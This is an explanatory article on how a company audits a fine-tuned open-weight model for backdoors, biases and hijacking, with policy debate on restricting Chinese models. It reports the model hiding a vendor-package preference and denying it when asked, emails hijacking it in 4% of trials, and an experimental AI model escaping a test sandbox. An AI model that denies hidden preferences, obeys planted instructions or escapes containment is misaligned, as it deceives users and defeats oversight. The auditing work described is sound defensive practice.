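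The model card names the base model and mentions 200,000 fine-tuning examples, some of them written by another AI model. When the company asks, the firm identifies that model but won't share the examples. An ancestry test on the weights gives a p-value of 0.001, which supports the card's claim about the base model.

The company then looks for tests that others have run. NIST lists US government assessments of a few open-weight models, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, but none covers this base model. Even an assessment of the base model wouldn't cover the European firm's changes.

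### Choosing comparison models

The company also runs most of its tests on the base model and on a model of similar size from an unrelated American developer. If a fault appears only in the fine-tuned model, the European firm's training probably caused it. If the base model has the fault too but the American model doesn't, the cause probably lies with the Chinese developer or its data. A fault in all three may come from text that most developers train on, or from a badly written test.

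### Paired tests and how many to run

A paired test gives the model the same task twice and changes one detail that shouldn't affect the answer. The company writes coding tasks such as "build the login page for a utility in Norway" and changes only the country. Each request starts a new conversation. Software removes the country's name from the code before another model scores the code's security, so the name can't influence the score.

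Suppose first that the company uses different tasks for each country. The number of independent answers it needs per country is:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. For a 5% significance level, *z*₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, *z*₂ is 0.84. To tell a failure rate of 27% from one of 19%, roughly the rates CrowdStrike reported, the company needs:

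*n* = 7.85 × (0.197 + 0.154) / 0.0064 ≈ 430

Bonferroni's method corrects for multiple comparisons by dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 120 comparisons, *z*₁ rises to 3.53 and *n* to about 1,050. Even if CrowdStrike's 250 answers per prompt were all independent, a study of that size would detect a real eight-point difference only 57% of the time without the correction and 8% of the time with it.

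Asking the same question repeatedly is a poor way to reach these numbers. If the company asked each question *m* times, and the answers to one question had a correlation of *r*, it would need 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many answers. With five answers per question and a correlation of 0.5, the requirement triples from 430 to about 1,290. CAISI has published a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and how much each source of variation contributes to differences in scores.

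Using the same tasks for both countries reduces the number required. What matters then is the share of tasks, *d*, on which one version of the code is vulnerable and the other isn't:

number of tasks = [*z*₁√*d* + *z*₂√(*d* − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²)]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The company estimates *d* at 20% from a small trial. The table shows what it would need to detect a rise from 19% to 27%:

| Number of comparisons | Different tasks: answers per country | Same tasks in both versions: number of tasks |
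|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 | 240 |
| 6 | 660 | 375 |
| 120 | 1,050 | 590 |

The company writes 400 tasks and runs each one for Norway and six other countries, which gives 2,800 answers. Taiwan differs most from Norway, with vulnerable code in 84 of 400 answers (21%) compared with 76 (19%). Only the Taiwan answer is vulnerable on 38 tasks, and only the Norway answer on 30, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% interval for Taiwan, widened to account for six comparisons, runs from 3.4 points lower than Norway to 7.4 points higher. The interval just excludes the eight-point rise that would have ruled the model out, but a smaller rise remains possible.

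To test customer service, a bilingual employee writes 500 complaints, each in English and Turkish, all from customers who qualify for a refund. The model offers the refund in 94% of the English conversations and 82% of the Turkish ones. The base model's figures are almost the same, at 95% and 83%, so the gap existed before the European firm's fine-tuning. The American model's figures are 95% and 92%. The company also asks the model to format 200 addresses in Taipei, and it adds "China" to 31 of them. The base model adds it to 34 and the American model to none.

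### Questioning the model with varied prompts

Paired tests cover only the differences the company thought of. To look for others, staff question the fine-tuned model and its base model without knowing which is which. They use an automated auditor, let the models continue unfinished documents, and repeat the most productive prompts in Turkish. They concentrate on who might benefit from a hidden preference, including the European firm, the Chinese developer and the company's competitors.

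When the fine-tuned model continues software manuals, it often mentions a package published by the European firm for logging, or recording what a program does. The company goes back to the 400 coding answers for Norway and finds the package in 36 of them. The base model never uses it on the same tasks. The package is harmless, but the model card doesn't list the preference, and asking the model about it directly produces a denial. An audit limited to Chinese political influence would have missed it.

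The company also gives the model 500 test emails with hidden instructions to send customer records to an outside address. The model tries to obey in 20 cases, or 4%.

### Comparing weights and scanning for triggers

The company subtracts the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model. It finds small changes in every layer, with no extra layers or unexplained code. Researchers have tested reading a trigger directly from weight differences only on much smaller models, so the company instead uses activation-matched fine-tuning, with the base model as the reference. Prompts about choosing software packages stand out, which fits the finding about the logging package.

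A scan with Microsoft's method raises no alarm. How much this lowers the chance of a backdoor depends on how well the scanner detects that kind of backdoor. Under the earlier illustrative assumptions of one backdoored model in 1,000 and an 88% detection rate, a clean scan lowers the chance from 0.1% to about 0.012%. If the scanner catches only 20% of backdoors made by a careful supplier, the chance falls to about 0.08%.

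### Retesting after changes

To save memory, the company plans to run a copy with its weights rounded to four bits. It treats this copy as a new model, so it records new hashes and repeats the tests. Most results hardly change, but the copy offers refunds in 77% of the Turkish conversations, down from 82%.

The tests the company needs to repeat depend on what it changes later. New standing instructions don't change the weights, so the company can skip the trigger scan but should repeat the paired tests and the service questions. If it gives the model a new tool, it has to repeat the hijacking tests with that tool available. If it adds a third language, it has to revisit the list of harms.

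### The findings

| Claim supported | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model is related to the base model named on its card | Ancestry test, p = 0.001 | What data either developer used |
| Code for the Taiwanese utility isn't vulnerable eight points more often than code for a Norwegian one | 400 paired tasks; difference of 2 points, interval −3.4 to +7.4 | Smaller differences, and clients the company didn't test |
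| Turkish-speaking customers get fewer of the refunds they qualify for | 82% against 94% in 500 paired complaints, and 77% after rounding | Whether sparse Turkish data or later training caused the gap |
| The model sometimes describes Taiwan as part of China | 31 of 200 addresses; none from the American model | How often this happens in longer text |
| The model favours its publisher's logging package | 36 of 400 answers, against none from the base model | Whether the firm intended this, and whether the model has other preferences |
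| Emails can hijack the model | 20 of 500 attempts | How often an attacker who adapts would succeed |
| The scanner detected no trigger | No alarm | Triggers the model doesn't leak, and triggers without fixed wording |

### Limiting the harm from what the audit missed

The company can reduce several of these risks without changing the model. It moves the refund decision to ordinary software that checks the purchase date and price, so the model only explains the result. Another program fills in the country in each address, and the company blocks the logging package.

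The service model can look up only the account of the customer who is logged in. A hijacked model therefore can't send an attacker the whole customer database, because it never has access to it. Automatic refunds stop at €2,000 a day. The most the company can lose through false refunds is:

maximum loss = daily limit × days before someone notices

If staff might take three days to notice, that is €6,000, whatever trigger or trick the attacker uses.

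For coding, the model works in an isolated sandbox with no internet access or passwords, and people review its changes. If automatic checks catch 70% of vulnerable answers and reviewers catch half of the rest, 15% get through, which would reduce a vulnerability rate of 19% to about 3%. Flaws designed to look harmless might get past both the checks and the reviewers.

Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, says security increasingly depends on the system around a model, including permissions and sandboxes. But isolation can also fail. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 and infiltrated Hugging Face's platform.

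The company also monitors the model in use. Staff read a random 200 of each day's 4,000 conversations, which gives them an 87% chance each day of seeing a fault that affects 1% of conversations. If a fault appears in only one conversation a day, the daily chance is 5%, and staff would need about two weeks to have an even chance of seeing it. Alerts for unusual actions, such as a run of refunds just below the limit, work better for rare faults. The company keeps complete logs so it can search for a trigger after an incident.

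After the audit, the company approves the model for customer service and the web portals, but not for writing software that can switch off a customer's electricity. A rare trigger there could cut power to thousands of homes, and no test in the audit could rule out such a trigger.

### What official guidance covers

New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) issued the closest official match to these steps, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), jointly with agencies from seven other countries, including Britain's cyber security centre and the US National Security Agency. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the additions listed for that year's revision include testing whether models behave as expected.

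Two other documents deal with the tests themselves. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft about testing language models. According to Executive Gov, the draft advises evaluators to report the uncertainty in their scores and not to draw conclusions beyond what the test covered. In July 2026, an international network of government AI institutes completed its first guide to good practice, NAAIMES (2026). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The guide does not cover attempts to make a model misbehave, tests of agents or the interpretation of results, which were the hardest parts of the company's audit.

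| Step | What the guidance offers | What the company has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Record the file | NCSC-NZ: hashes, signatures and a register of approved versions | Which settings to record |
| Documents and ancestry | NCSC-NZ: an AI bill of materials, which lists a model's components and data sources | What to do when the supplier won't provide one |
| Comparison models | NCSC-NZ: compare several models, and protect the comparison data from tampering | Which models to choose |
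| Paired tests | NIST and CAISI: ways to measure uncertainty | Which details to change, and what difference matters |
| Varied questioning | NAAIMES leaves it out | Almost everything |
| Weights and triggers | NCSC-NZ: scanners for malicious content | How to look for a learned trigger |
| Retesting | NCSC-NZ: initial and periodic tests | Which tests to repeat after which change |
| Limits and monitoring | NCSC-NZ: minimum permissions, and monitoring of inputs and outputs | Spending limits and alerts |

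NCSC-NZ acknowledges that a hash can't reveal changes made before publication and that the effectiveness of security tools can be hard to verify. It also recommends pruning, compressing and fine-tuning models before use to reduce some poisoning attacks, but these treatments can leave a backdoor working and change other behaviour. A company that follows this advice should test the model again afterwards.

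In May 2026, NIST expected to publish draft security guidance for AI agents by early autumn and to finish it by 2027, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026).

### Using open models freely

The company still has to accept some risk, and people disagree about who should decide how much. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would leave it to users. Just Security quotes him as saying, "Open-source models that are excellent should be used."

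In July 2026, 32 companies and industry organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, published a letter against premature restrictions on open-weight models. *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, summarises their case. They argue that open weights let an organisation control its own data and avoid depending on one supplier, and let many independent teams look for flaws. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

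Hugging Face's response to the OpenAI incident illustrates that last argument. Hall reports that the company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial American models. Their safety restrictions prevented them from examining some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model. A ban would have made its investigation harder.

The argument about independent teams is weaker. The meter company could compare weights and scan for triggers only because it had the files, but having access doesn't mean anyone has examined them. Many small companies can't afford such an audit, and thousands of users may each assume somebody else has done one. The signatories themselves acknowledge "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are hard to trace. Just Security also complains that the industry letter never mentions China, so the letter doesn't address the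 concern about who trained the model.

### Testing first

In the Just Security proposal, Remler wants the US government to test Chinese models, publish the results and develop standards, then base restrictions on the evidence. He argues that a ban can't recall weights people have already downloaded and would look arbitrary to businesses and allies without published evidence. He estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing by CAISI.

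Shared testing would save thousands of companies from repeating the same work, and it can be quick. Remler, who worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department, says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release but that the results weren't published for months. American and British testers later assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published their results within days. NIST can't make its standards binding, but contracts could require companies to follow them, as defence contracts did with its rules for protecting sensitive government information.

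The proposal overstates what testing can establish when it treats the presence of backdoors as measurable and says that a model meeting the standards "would be considered safe". Tests can measure how often emails hijack a model or how often it repeats official positions. They can find a backdoor, but they can't show that a model has none. A standard would be more accurate if it certified specific results for a specific file. Even then, the European firm's logging package shows why a certificate for a base model shouldn't carry over to fine-tuned versions.

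The last stage of the proposal also relies less on testing than its title suggests. Remler's two precedents for restrictions are the US ban on Kaspersky's antivirus software and the rule against Chinese technology in connected cars. Both depend on which country's law governs the supplier. In Kaspersky's case, the government acted regardless of how well the product worked.

### Restricting models by country of origin

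The House report of November 2026 goes further on origin, though it doesn't propose a general ban for private companies. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises its 12 recommendations, which would bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The recommendations also include systematic testing, an American open-weight programme, a standard for tracing where models come from and an AI bill of materials. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that they would also bar these models from federal systems, with a narrow process for exceptions.

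The report's five findings explain why the chairmen want to act now:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track. Bot Mutiny gives the Chinese share of downloads from the leading site as 41%.
2. Price, flexibility and performance drive adoption, and the United States has no competitive alternative.
3. Much of China's progress depends on abilities copied from American models.
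4. China deliberately uses open-weight models to make other countries dependent on it.
5. The models are becoming more capable, and ordinary tests may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner compare the situation with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue AI models will be harder to remove, because people can rename them and build them into other products.

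The fifth finding is the best argument for a rule based on origin. If tests can't rule out a rare trigger, users have to rely partly on trust in the supplier, and a developer under Chinese jurisdiction may have to obey a government with reasons to plant one. The meter company reasoned similarly when it kept the model away from software that can cut off electricity.

However, the company would have refused that permission to a model from any country, because origin is a poor guide to what a model contains. An outsider who plants text on the web could poison the training data of an American or a Chinese developer. Anyone applying an origin rule also has to decide what counts as Chinese. The meter company's model came from a European firm, which had built it on a Chinese base model. Two of the faults in the audit came from the base model and a third from the European firm.

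The comparison with Huawei has limits too. DoorDash told investigators that replacing one embedded model could take six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately in most of its other uses. IANS points out that a company can also keep running a downloaded model after its developer changes the terms for newer versions. That reduces the developer's commercial power over existing users but doesn't change behaviour already in the weights.

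US officials have discussed a milder option, making companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The aim is to discourage use without new restrictions. Airbnb responded that it runs overwhelmingly on American models and uses only a few Chinese ones, through approved US providers. Remler objects that such disclosures mean little without published test results. With disclosure, though, Cursor's users would still have known which developer's model they were using.
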